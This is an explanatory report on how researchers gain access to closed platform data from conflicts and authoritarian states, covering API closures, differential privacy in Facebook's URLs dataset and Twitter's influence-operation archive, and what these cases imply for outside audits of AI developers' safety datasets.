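# How researchers get access to closed social media data from conflicts and authoritarian states, and what this implies for auditing AI developers' safety datasets

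## What data is held back, and what an outside audit would check

Social media companies hold some of the most detailed records of recent wars and of the propaganda of authoritarian governments, including posts, material that moderators took down, and logs that show who ran an account and from where. Historians, prosecutors and human rights groups want these records as evidence, but they can rarely just copy them. Usually the company sets the rules on who may use the data, for what purpose, where, and what they may publish, though sometimes a court, an archive or a law sets them instead. These rules, and the institutions and technology that carry them out, form an *access regime*.

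AI developers hold data that poses a similar problem. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it will, for example, help a user make a weapon or break into a network. The developer keeps the test questions, the model's answers and the scores, and gathers reports of misuse after release. This collection is a *safety dataset*, and the public normally sees only a summary of it. An *audit* is an outside check of the dataset's content, completeness and scoring, and of whether the developer's published claims follow from it. Social media platforms have let outsiders study their data on varying terms since about 2010, with many problems, and that experience is useful for designing audits of data that its owner will not publish.

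### Public posts, removed content and internal logs

EU SEE's *Navigating Data Access for Social Media Monitoring*, written for civil society groups, makes the usual distinction between content that any account holder can see and content that the ordinary interface never shows. For conflict records, it helps to divide the hidden data further, because a leaked private message and a leaked login record harm people in different ways.

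Public posts, with their comments, reaction counts and timestamps, are more dangerous in bulk than when read one at a time. With a few million posts, a security service can search for everyone who praised a protest, and a researcher's copy may preserve a post that its author deleted when the government changed. Removing names gives weak protection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), written by a working group of researchers, journalists and former platform staff, cites a 2010 study showing that outsiders could re-identify supposedly anonymous Facebook profiles.

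Removed or private content is often better evidence than what stays public. After The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, it asked a US court to order Facebook to produce Myanmar officials' posts and messages, many of which the company had taken down in 2018. Facebook agreed to hand over some of the records but resisted releasing private accounts. In *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the company on the private communications. A leak of such material would put incitement back into circulation. It could also expose victims and witnesses who appear in footage, and anyone who wrote privately to an official, whether as an accomplice or to plead for a relative.

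Internal records include the identities of page administrators, phone numbers, and the IP addresses (network addresses that can reveal a location) from which people log in. These records help researchers identify state propaganda. If forty "local" news pages log in from one office, they are probably one operation. But police can use the same data to find a critic. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, took a luxury watch and $200,000 from a Saudi official and passed on information about dissidents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. DW reported that, according to the FBI, he and a Twitter engineer had looked up emails, phone numbers and IP addresses. Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that more than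 6,000 accounts were affected. The records leaked from inside the company, with no outside researcher involved, so keeping data in-house does not guarantee its safety either.

### From open interfaces to closed access

From around 2010, many platforms offered an application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data in bulk. Companies built these mainly for commercial developers, and research was a by-product. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the years that followed as a golden age, with Twitter the most generous of the large platforms. In 2016, Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and widened researchers' access in 2019.

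The first large closure came in 2018, when Facebook severely restricted its API for everyone, including researchers. It did this in response to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' personal data obtained through the API. At the time, this left no way to collect Facebook data systematically without breaking the company's terms.

Twitter ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. International Crisis Group's *Why a Small Change at Twitter Could Have Big Consequences* (2023) gives the new price of 50 million tweets a month as $42,000; the free interface had carried 1 per cent of all tweets. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian university laboratory NetLab UFRJ, uses as a benchmark a well-known 2018 study of false news that drew on about 14.5 million posts. Under the pay-per-use pricing that X (formerly Twitter) introduced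 in 2026, that data would cost an estimated $72,500, and downloading it would take more than seven months at the cap of 2 million posts a month.

Reddit tightened its terms in 2023 too, and on 14 August 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle. Researchers had used the tool to trace Islamic State propaganda and the denial of war crimes in Ukraine, according to a letter from civil society groups to Meta, published by Human Rights Watch (2024). The replacement, the Meta Content Library, keeps its bulk data in a clean room, a remote research environment that users cannot freely copy data from. Fortune (2024) reported that only academics and nonprofits may apply, which excludes most news organisations.

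Privacy was a real reason for platforms to restrict access in 2018. It explains the later steps less well, because charging for data does not protect users' privacy. A customer paying $42,000 a month could still get the tweets that a doctoral student no longer could. Musk said that bots and manipulators had abused the free interface. Mimizuka and colleagues also point to a commercial motive, because developers of large language models need huge amounts of text and platforms now guard theirs as an asset. Whatever the motives, each company could close its interface on its own. *Price, proficiency, or permission* (Lukito and Mimizuka, 2026) stresses how short-lived access by permission tends to be.

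### Who can still study a war

International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, gave Sudan as its example of what researchers lose when access is restricted. Fighting broke out there in April 2023, the same month Twitter restricted its interface, and hijacked and fake accounts soon appeared. In earlier conflicts, such as the 2019 battle for Tripoli in Libya, researchers had used the open interface to expose disinformation by both sides. The organisation estimated that in Sudan a handful of people could examine partial data, where hundreds might have done so before. This is an informed estimate, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't seem to be based on a count.

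Surveys point the same way, though their samples are small. Faust and Arnaudo (2025), in *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, report 28 replies from an international network of fact-checkers, activists and civil society researchers. Three quarters said research had become harder. One Iraqi group had given ten employees access to CrowdTangle but got only one of them into the Meta Content Library. Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 responses, largely through academic associations. Of the 21 respondents who had applied to TikTok, ten had been refused and none accepted by the time they answered. Of the 31 who had applied to Twitter, nine had got access. Many applications were still pending, and some people obtained access later.

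Country rules add another barrier. In June 2023 TikTok took applications only from US universities and institutions. By that December it had added Europe, which still meant, as Baker (2023), in *Policy Is Urgently Necessary to Enable Social Media Research*, pointed out, that an American could study misinformation about Gaza more easily than a Palestinian or an Israeli could. The present rules, in TikTok's *Research Tools*, are wider:

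- Academic institutions may apply from the United States, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland.
- Non-profit research bodies may apply from the EU, and TikTok is trying the service out with selected researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.
- Brazilian universities and nonprofits may apply if they study the safety of young people online.

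A university in Kyiv, Khartoum, Yangon or Baghdad still does not qualify under this list. EU law offers another route for research on risks to the EU, but how far it applies beyond Europe is a separate question.

Meta, by contrast, is open to researchers from anywhere except jurisdictions under US, British, EU or UN sanctions, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It also leaves out public material from China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo. A Facebook page appears in the library only if at least one administrator has a stated location outside those countries. A propaganda page whose administrators all gave Beijing as their location would therefore be missing, even if its whole audience lived in Kenya.

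There is some reason to be cautious about where researchers work. *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Samuel, 2025) draws on a survey of 91 technology researchers, some of whom described police in Venezuela confiscating computers and soldiers or police searching Palestinian researchers' phones at checkpoints. A dataset on a seized laptop can endanger everyone in it. A remote environment addresses this risk by avoiding local copies while still giving the researcher access. Turning researchers away also means losing knowledge of the places concerned. In Tech Policy Press' *Can An Alliance Get Access to Platform Data for African Researchers?*, one participant warns that Africans may have to find European partners to study their own countries.

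Open interfaces had not corrected this imbalance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites a review of papers published in ten leading journals between 2017 and 2021, which found that nearly half relied on Twitter alone and two thirds dealt only with Western countries. Researchers used the data that was easy to get. Some now build their own tools, such as Phoenix, a free monitoring platform for mediators that its makers describe in Build Up's *How social media insights shape real world peace*. Others risk a lawsuit by scraping, which means collecting pages automatically without permission.

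### Custodians, data trusts and the Five Safes

The *custodian* of a dataset is the body that stores it and controls access to it. The custodian may be the company that produced the data, as with Meta's own clean room, or another organization, such as the University of Michigan's social science archive, which hosts an approved alternative.

People often call any independent body that holds data for research a *data trust*. In the strict sense, the term means a custodian with a legal duty to act for named beneficiaries, much as a trustee looks after property for an heir. A university that hosts data under a contract with a platform has to follow the contract's terms, and may have to delete everything when the contract ends. A trustee has to put the beneficiaries first when interests conflict, and a court can enforce that duty. Somebody must name the beneficiaries, which is awkward for conflict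 records because the account holders may include both the survivors of a massacre and the soldiers who boasted about it online.

Comparing access regimes takes a checklist because they differ in so many details. Statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised the most widely used one, the Five Safes, in the early 2000s for confidential survey and business records. It also applies to platform data and, more loosely, to AI safety data.

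| | Question | For conflict records | For an AI safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Does the purpose justify the use? | Documenting atrocities, as against tracing critics | Checking a safety claim, as against copying a rival's methods |
| Safe people | Will these users keep to the rules? | Vetting of identity, employer and ties to governments | Vetting for competing interests and, for some topics, security clearance |
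| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent copying? | A clean room in place of a download | The same, with no route by which questions could reach training data |
| Safe data | How much harm could the records do if they escaped? | Removing names, coarsening locations | Withholding the most dangerous answers, removing user details |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results give a record away? | An output check for small groups and quotations | An output check for test questions and hazardous detail |

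A custodian adjusts the five together. Strict settings and careful vetting can make up for very detailed data, and heavily blurred data can go to almost anyone. The scheme doesn't cover whether the data is complete, which matters a great deal for an audit. All five concern the harm that access might do, so a custodian could score well on every one while supplying a dataset with half its records missing.

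### What AI developers keep closed, and why

Safety datasets fall into four types, and the reasons for secrecy differ among them.

*Test questions with answer keys* measure what a model knows or will agree to do. Examples include multiple-choice questions on virology and lists of requests the model should refuse. They are kept private mainly to avoid contamination. If the questions leak into a later model's training data, that model may score well or refuse the requests because it has seen the test. Some questions are also hazardous because their correct answers give instructions, for example on making a pathogen more transmissible.

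*Model transcripts with scores* record what the model did, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and the score a person or another model gave it. Hazardous content is a stronger reason for withholding data here, because the transcripts that matter most to an auditor are those in which the safeguards failed. Trade secrets are another reason, since a competitor could train its own model on the answers.

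*Safety training data* consists of the examples and rankings from which a model learns to refuse or to answer with care. Developers treat it mainly as a trade secret. Publishing it would also help attackers, who could look for kinds of requests that the examples do not cover.

*User incident records* are conversations and account details that a developer keeps after suspected misuse or harm. The main reason for withholding them is privacy, and of all the withheld data they are the most similar to a platform's internal logs. A file that links an account to questions about a banned political movement would interest the same officials who paid for Twitter's records.

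Some of these reasons expire sooner than others. Contamination stops mattering once a developer retires a test, so the developer could then publish the old questions, as examination boards do with past papers. Trade secrets lose value within a few years at most, because the field moves quickly. The danger of releasing a weapon recipe or a user's identity fades slowly, if at all. None of the four reasons rules out inspection by a few people under controlled conditions. For example, an auditor can read test questions in a sealed environment without contaminating the test, provided that nothing leaves that environment.

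### The questions an audit could answer

An outside auditor with enough access could put four questions to a safety dataset:

1. Do the items measure what the developer claims they measure?
2. Are any items, runs or incidents missing?
3. Are the scores right?
4. Do the published figures follow from the scores?

Experts have to judge whether the test items measure the right thing. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives little help with biological weapons, based on a test of textbook questions. A biologist might object that the test measures recall, while the hard part of such work is fixing experiments that go wrong. The biologist would have to read the questions, or a fair sample of them, to find this problem, because it would not show up in summary scores.

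Missing items are harder to find because the auditor needs some independent idea of what should be there, which platform researchers have often had. A media scholar interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues asked TikTok's interface for a politician's videos from a single month and got ten, although the politician's profile showed twelve. Repeating the query returned nine. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) systematically audits research interfaces by comparing what they return with what users see. A safety dataset has no public profile to compare it with. If a developer ran a test six times and filed the best three results, an auditor could discover this only from records made before the selection, such as computing logs or a dated test plan.

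An auditor can check scores by regrading a random sample, but a small sample can miss enough errors to distort a claim about rare failures. Suppose an auditor regrades 200 of 5,000 transcripts and finds no mistakes. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate is then below about 1.5 per cent (the shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size), which still allows for some 75 wrong scores. If the developer claims that the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of cases, or 50 transcripts, the undetected errors could more than double that figure. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would have to regrade more than 2,200 transcripts. Auditors checking rare failures therefore need access to much of the dataset, or a reliable way to pick out the doubtful transcripts.

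The last question requires the least access. Given a table with one row for each attempt, showing the item, the model version and the score, an auditor can recompute the published percentage without reading any hazardous answers. Most of the work is checking definitions. A refusal rate of 99 per cent may be based on one attempt at each request or on ten. If attempts are independent, a model that refuses 99 times in 100 will comply at least once in ten tries on nearly 10 per cent of requests. The table may also show that the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released.

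## Sharing data with noise added in the Facebook URLs dataset

Social Science One was an early attempt to let outsiders study a platform's internal data without giving them individual users' records. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set it up in 2018 as an intermediary between Facebook and academics. Its main product, the Facebook URLs dataset, lists how many people saw, clicked on and shared each of 38 million web addresses (URLs). Facebook added random noise to those counts so that nobody could use them to work out what a particular person had done.

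### An intermediary between Facebook and researchers

In March 2018 King visited Facebook to ask for better data access for academics. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke as he was packing to leave, and three days later Facebook asked him to study the 2016 US election, according to slides from a talk by King, Evans and colleagues (2020), *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data*. King wanted all the relevant data and the right to publish without Facebook's approval, but Facebook was reluctant to give both to the same person.

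He and Persily therefore split the two rights between two groups. A small commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see everything and give up the right to publish from it. They would vouch for the data, or announce that Facebook had broken the agreement. Other academics would apply to use particular datasets and could publish what they liked. Eight foundations paid for the grants, and the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, organised peer review of the proposals. Financial Advisor's 2018 article *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject* called the structure "baroque" and noted that Facebook would help pick the commission.

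King and Persily expected to have data ready in about two months, but it took twenty, according to their *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy law and waiting for the company to build systems that could share data safely. The method of protecting the data also changed during the project. The partners had planned to rely on k-anonymity, which means releasing only records that at least k people have in common. Privacy specialists objected that this gave no real guarantee, according to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020). Facebook paid four of that paper's five authors as outside privacy advisers, though they kept full editorial control.

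Meanwhile, Facebook's partners were already awarding grants. In April 2019 two Facebook managers welcomed the first recipients, more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries (Schrage and Nayak, 2019, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*). By August there were 83 researchers, but they had only part of the data they had expected, and some could not complete their projects. The foundations then gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the data (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). The Council stopped reviewing new proposals but paid existing grants in full.

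In September, Facebook released an interim dataset covering 32 million URLs. Social Science One listed its contents as public shares, users' reports of false news, spam and hate speech, and a few other details. The dataset didn't show how many people had seen each link. The Hewlett Foundation and the other funders decided not to extend their support, and the original grant programme closed at the end of the year. John Arnold, one of the funders, complained that "little could be learned" from what Facebook had provided, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019). In December, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee, together with King and Persily, called the situation "untenable".

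The full dataset launched a few weeks later, on 17 January 2020 according to *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020). King and Persily announced it in February.

### What the dataset contains

One table has a row for each URL, with its title, the date of its first post and any verdict from fact-checkers. A much larger table breaks down the actions people took. A row might show how many women aged 25 to 34 in Italy viewed, clicked, liked or shared a particular link in March 2018. For US users, the table also includes a score for "political page affinity", which Facebook estimated from the pages each person followed. The first release had about 635 billion rows and more than 10 trillion numbers. Each person counts only once per link and type of action, so someone who clicked five times appears as one click.

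A URL qualified if users had shared it publicly more than about 100 times. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, researchers had originally expected to get every URL that at least 20 accounts had shared, as long as one of those shares was public.

The dataset grew after its release. By May 2021 it held 41.7 million URLs, as Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) report in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*. OpenDP's *Community News* describes a version with 17 trillion values from 46 countries, and by 2022 it held more than 40 trillion. Researchers worked on Facebook's servers under a contract. Bailey and colleagues could not download the data, so they had no earlier version to compare with the one they used. They sent their paper to Facebook for a privacy review before publication, and the company requested no changes.

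### How differential privacy works

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the results of an analysis. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's records. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as counting clicks and adding noise. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

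Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection. If both ε and δ (delta) are zero, every result is exactly as likely with the person's records as without them. In practice δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Kifer and colleagues explain ε by imagining a spy who looks at the published results and guesses whether a certain person is in the data. The spy accepts a 5 per cent risk of saying yes when the person is absent. If the person is present, the spy will say yes at most 5 × e^ε per cent of the time. That limit is about 14 per cent when ε is 1. It reaches 100 per cent when ε is 3, so it no longer constrains the spy.

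Each additional release from the same records weakens the privacy protection, because in the simplest accounting the ε values of the releases add up. A custodian therefore has a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total ε, and has to ration the questions it answers.

Facebook chose a weaker form of the guarantee, which protects single actions. Here D and D′ differ by one action, such as one user's click on one link, rather than by all of that user's actions. A person can plausibly deny having clicked on a banned newspaper's article, but the protection weakens as their actions accumulate, so an activist who shares links all day is less protected than someone who shares one a month. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, an ε of 0.001 for each action gives someone with 1,000 actions roughly the protection of an ε of 1, and someone with 3,000 actions roughly that of an ε of 3.

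This choice let Facebook add much less noise, a reason given in the dataset's documentation and quoted in *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. Kifer and colleagues call it a "principled compromise" and urge organisations to move to protecting whole users.

The dataset's codebook gives the privacy settings. For each type of action, 99 per cent of users have protection equivalent to an ε of 0.41, with a δ of 1 in 100,000, according to a summary on the privacy blog Ted is writing things. For all types of action combined, 96.6 per cent of users have an ε of 1.69. In the guessing game, the spy's success rate would be at most about 7.5 per cent with an ε of 0.41 and 27 per cent with an ε of 1.69. The remaining users, who are the most active, have weaker protection.

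To reach these levels, Facebook drew noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and added it to every count. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a study of recommendation systems, cites these standard deviations from the codebook:

| Type of action | Standard deviation of the noise | Range for 95 per cent of the noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Views | 2,228 | ±4,367 |
| Likes | 22 | ±43 |
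| Each of five emoji reactions | 10 | ±20 |

Views need far more noise than likes because people view links far more often than they like them. The standard deviation of the noise is √(k / 2ρ), where ρ (rho) is a related privacy parameter that Facebook set at 0.0052, and k is the number of actions that 99 per cent of users do not exceed. Working backwards from the table gives k values of about 1 for an emoji reaction, 5 for likes and 52,000 for views. Over 31 months, 52,000 views is about 55 links a day.

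Some published counts are negative, and a link can appear to have fewer shares than "shares without clicks". Facebook left these impossible values in on purpose. The noise averages zero, so sums over many rows are right on average. Rounding negative counts up to zero would have inflated the totals.

### Bias in regressions, and how to correct it

Researchers often want to know how one quantity varies with another, for example whether links with more views also attract more reports of false news. They usually use linear regression, which estimates a slope, here the number of extra reports for each extra view. In a regression with one explanatory variable, noise in that variable makes the estimated slope too small, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

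The slope is the covariance of views and reports divided by the variance of views, the explanatory variable. Suppose the true variance of views is 100 and the noise has a variance of 25. The noise is unrelated to the reports, so it leaves the covariance unchanged on average. But the variance of the published views is 100 + 25 = 125, so the estimated slope is 100/125 = 0.8 of its true value. If the true slope is 2, the researcher will find about 1.6, and having billions of rows will make the estimate very precise without removing this error.

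Because Facebook published the size of the noise, researchers can undo this. They subtract the known 25 from the observed 125 and divide by 100, as they would have with clean data. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) adapts this kind of correction to huge datasets. Evans and King also warn that in regressions with several variables, noise can exaggerate effects or reverse their sign. They released their method as free software, and Facebook produced its own version for the researchers' workspace.

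The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In this example, a researcher needs at least 25 per cent more rows to match the precision of clean data, and more than that if the relationship is strong. If the noise variance were 900 instead of 25, the uncorrected slope would shrink to a tenth of its true value, and a researcher using the correction would need at least ten times as many rows as with clean data.

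Analysing the data without correcting for the added noise can give misleading results, which is worse than losing precision. In a small simulation in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020), 95 per cent confidence regions from an ordinary regression on noisy data rarely contained the true values. The problem also arises beyond Facebook's data. *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices* (2026) applies the same type of correction to statistics about people's friendships.

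### Why small countries and rare events suffer most

Facebook added the same amount of noise to a count of 50 views as to a count of 5 million. To find out how many people in a country saw a link in a given month, a researcher has to add up 21 rows (seven age groups times three genders), each with its own noise. The noise in each row has a standard deviation of 2,228 views, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √21, or about 10,200 views, and the total can be off by 20,000. That is an error of 0.4 per cent for a link that 5 million people saw. If only 5,000 people in a small country saw the link, the published total could plausibly be anything from minus 15,000 to 25,000.

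Pooling links helps, because independent errors partly cancel out. With 10,000 links of 5,000 views each, the total would be 50 million views, give or take 2 million. But a massacre in a small country might produce only 40 such links, with a total of 200,000 views, give or take about 127,000. A researcher could hardly tell from that whether interest had doubled from one month to the next.

Bailey and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. Their 95 per cent interval for views of Fox News links was 22.2 to 22.3 billion. They counted 130 links from one small site, livebr0adcast.com, that fact-checkers had rated false or partly false, but could say only that these had between about 556,000 and 2 million views.

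The 100-share threshold causes a different problem. It makes fake news overrepresented in the dataset, and knowing the noise settings doesn't help to fix that. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, compared the dataset with a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the market research company Nielsen recorded. In the Facebook data for December 2018, 10 per cent of clicks went to sites known for fake news, compared with 2.5 per cent of the panel's clicks from Facebook. People tend to share fake news publicly, whereas they often click on shopping links and advertisements without sharing them, so fake news passed the threshold more often. Facebook's dataset included 84 per cent of the fake news links in the panel sample, but 23 per cent of the links that weren't news.

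Allen and colleagues also warn against comparing countries, because a false story in India is much more likely to reach 100 shares than one in a small country. A researcher studying propaganda in The Gambia, for example, would therefore start with fewer links, and the noise would obscure much of the data on them.

### The missing American users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data left out about half of its US users. The company had included only people who engaged with political pages enough for it to estimate their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Facebook said the data for other countries did not appear to be affected.

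Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published in its Widely Viewed Content Report, according to Engadget. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised to researchers by email and on a conference call. Giglietto had been one of the European advisers who asked in 2019 for independent auditors to verify platform data.

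Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of affected studies. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes the Washington Post as reporting an unknown number of papers. Bailey and colleagues added a note saying that their results described only the half of US users with a political score. Allen and colleagues reran their analysis on corrected data and published the results in *Addendum to* their research note. The table gives the percentage of clicks in December 2018:

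| | Facebook data, original | Facebook data, corrected | Nielsen panel, only links in Facebook's data | Nielsen panel, all links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake news | 10 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Other news | 38 | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Not news | 52 | 57 | 55 | 74 |

The overstatement of fake news fell from a factor of four to about three, so the main finding still held. Because the missing users clicked on fake news less often than the others, the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. That counts against the idea that the company left them out to make itself look better.

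The table also shows that a sign of the error was visible before Giglietto found it. When Allen and colleagues restricted the Nielsen panel to links in Facebook's dataset, they got 7 per cent fake news, compared with 10 per cent in Facebook's own data. At the time, the gap could have had other explanations, such as the panel covering only desktop computers, but it disappeared after the correction.

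Noise helped the error last so long, though it could not have hidden half the country by itself, because it is negligible in a total of billions of views. It did interfere with the simplest check, looking up a few links whose true audience is known, because a mismatch on a link with a modest audience could just be noise. More importantly, the privacy budget limited the summary statistics that could have served as a reference. Meta says in its *URL Shares FAQ* that many researchers asked for data summaries and that it could not satisfy all these requests while guaranteeing privacy. It also discourages comparisons with other datasets, on the grounds that differences in coverage would make them misleading. That is reasonable advice for estimating exact numbers, but Giglietto found the error by making such a comparison. Differential privacy limits what the published figures reveal about people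 but does not prove that the figures are complete.

### Was privacy a pretext?

Some critics, including researchers with access to the dataset, thought Facebook was using privacy to avoid scrutiny. They pointed out that Facebook's own CrowdTangle showed exact reaction counts for public posts, and that a user could click through to the names of people who had reacted. They argued that if European law required noise in the URLs dataset, it should have required it in CrowdTangle too. They also asked why Facebook needed a sharing threshold, vetted users and a locked workspace in addition to the mathematical privacy guarantee that the noise provided.

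The restrictions also happened to protect Facebook from awkward findings. Disinformation campaigns often involve small sets of links, which the noise obscures most. Counting each user once per link hides accounts that interact with the same link repeatedly. The data begins in January 2017, so it misses the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum. The critics estimated that the average row had fewer than seven views, while the added noise had a standard deviation of more than 2,000, and concluded that the dataset was useless for most purposes.

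King and Persily agreed with part of this. They had thought that combining users into groups, vetting researchers and monitoring their work would protect privacy well enough, and they rejected Facebook's reading of the EU's data protection law and of its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. But they pointed out that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica and would face the consequences if their more relaxed reading was wrong. Regulators seemed to accept differential privacy, which made it "a technological solution to a political problem". King and Persily wrote that the original data was "not on offer". They asked governments to give companies legal protection for sharing data with researchers, and to make sharing compulsory.

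The critics' comparison with CrowdTangle is convincing for likes and shares on public posts, since anyone with access to CrowdTangle could already see them. It is less convincing for views, because what people read is more private than what they choose to share, and King and Persily said no internet company had given academics such data before. The critics' average is also less damning than it looks, because most links get hardly any attention in most months, and the totals for large groups of links are accurate. None of this settles what Facebook intended, since an honest fear of regulators and a wish to avoid bad publicity would have led to much the same dataset as bad faith would have. Even Arnold, who had helped pay for the project, was not convinced the company had acted in bad faith, though he admitted to some cynicism.

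### Where noise would work for AI safety data

Of the data AI developers withhold, user incident records suit this method best. Suppose a developer bans 1,200 accounts in a month for trying to write malware. It could publish that total with noise of standard deviation 10, and the figure would usually be within 20 of the truth, close enough to show whether misuse was rising. If it counted each account only once, protecting one entry would also protect the whole person, which the noise in Facebook's dataset did not do. The developer would have to choose a few breakdowns in advance, because each table uses up some of the privacy budget. It should also publish the noise settings so that outsiders can correct their estimates.

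Adding noise works badly for rare incidents, which are often the most serious. If three accounts in a month sought help with a biological weapon, the same noise could change the published count to zero or fifteen. A developer would do better to describe such cases individually to a few vetted people.

Adding noise does not work for sharing test questions and transcripts, because the sensitive part is usually the text itself, and randomly changing a question's wording makes it a different question. Noise also makes scores hard to check. If a model failed in 50 of 5,000 transcripts, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to that count would usually give a failure rate between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. With the same noise added to a single score of 0 or 1, an auditor could not reliably tell which it was. Auditors who check what a test measures, or regrade its transcripts, need to see individual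 records, which differential privacy is designed to hide.

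## Twitter's archive of state-backed influence operations

Twitter's archive covered *influence operations*, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion, usually through fake accounts. From October 2018, the company published the exact posts of accounts that it had removed and linked to governments or ruling parties. Facebook's URLs dataset, by contrast, was meant to cover everyone but added noise to every count. Researchers using Twitter's archive had to trust the company's judgement about which accounts belonged in it.

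### What Twitter published

The archive came out of the inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Twitter's first release listed 3,841 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm with links to the Kremlin, and 770 that may have come from Iran. The files contained more than 10 million tweets and 2 million images, videos and broadcasts, the oldest from 2009. Tumblr had published a list of Russian usernames earlier in the same year as Twitter's release, but Twitter's archive was still the only one of its kind three years later, according to François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*.

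By February 2021, Twitter counted more than 85,000 accounts from 20 countries in its archive. In late 2021, it put the total at 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets and nine terabytes of media. It also added 3,465 accounts from Mexico, China, Russia, Tanzania, Uganda and Venezuela. The archive includes accounts from democracies too, such as 130 fake accounts in a 2019 release that Twitter linked to a Catalan independence party.

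These totals are hard to reconcile. The number of countries fell from 20 to 17 while the archive grew. X's page on the archive still lists 37 datasets for the whole period to early 2022, the same number as before the last batch. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts about 120 million tweets from 84,262 accounts in the releases up to 2021, well short of 200 million. Different ways of counting joint operations, such as one run from both Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, may explain some of the difference in the number of countries, but not the difference in the number of tweets.

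### Hashed files for everyone, names for approved researchers

Before releasing data on an operation, Twitter removed the accounts and investigated who ran them, which took from several days to many months. It then often gave an outside group, such as the Stanford Internet Observatory, early access to the data to publish its own analysis. Next, it put a partial version of the files online for anyone to download. Researchers had to apply for the full version.

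The two versions differed only in how they identified accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. The public file replaced these accounts' user IDs and screen names with *hashes*, which are strings of characters computed from the originals. The same name always produces the same hash, so a researcher could follow one account through the whole file and map who had retweeted whom without learning the account's name. Twitter did not redact the tweets themselves.

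X explains that it hashed these fields in case the files included genuine users or people whose accounts had been hacked. Gizmodo called the cutoff arbitrary when the archive opened, and Twitter declined to explain it. Hashing did not protect hacked users above the cutoff, such as someone with 6,000 followers. Even for users below it, anyone who had saved a copy of a tweet before its removal could search for the wording and find out which hash belonged to its author.

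Researchers with the unhashed files signed a data licence. According to X, it allows them to use the data only for research, within specific limits and with suitable security.

### What the archive revealed about Russia and Turkey

Within hours, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported that the Internet Research Agency had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The agency had started out targeting Russians, though American debate had treated it as a weapon against US elections. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* also concluded that the Russian and Iranian accounts did not seem to have influenced public debate much outside the United States.

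In June 2020 Twitter released 7,340 accounts and almost 37 million tweets that it attributed to the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. *Information Operations in Turkey* (Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee, 2021) used this data to investigate whether the operation had continued through accounts that Twitter had not removed. The researchers picked out 13 live accounts that behaved like the removed ones, then collected all their followers and the accounts they followed. They excluded President Erdoğan and the accounts he followed, and kept only accounts created in 2020, which left 7,973 suspected accounts.

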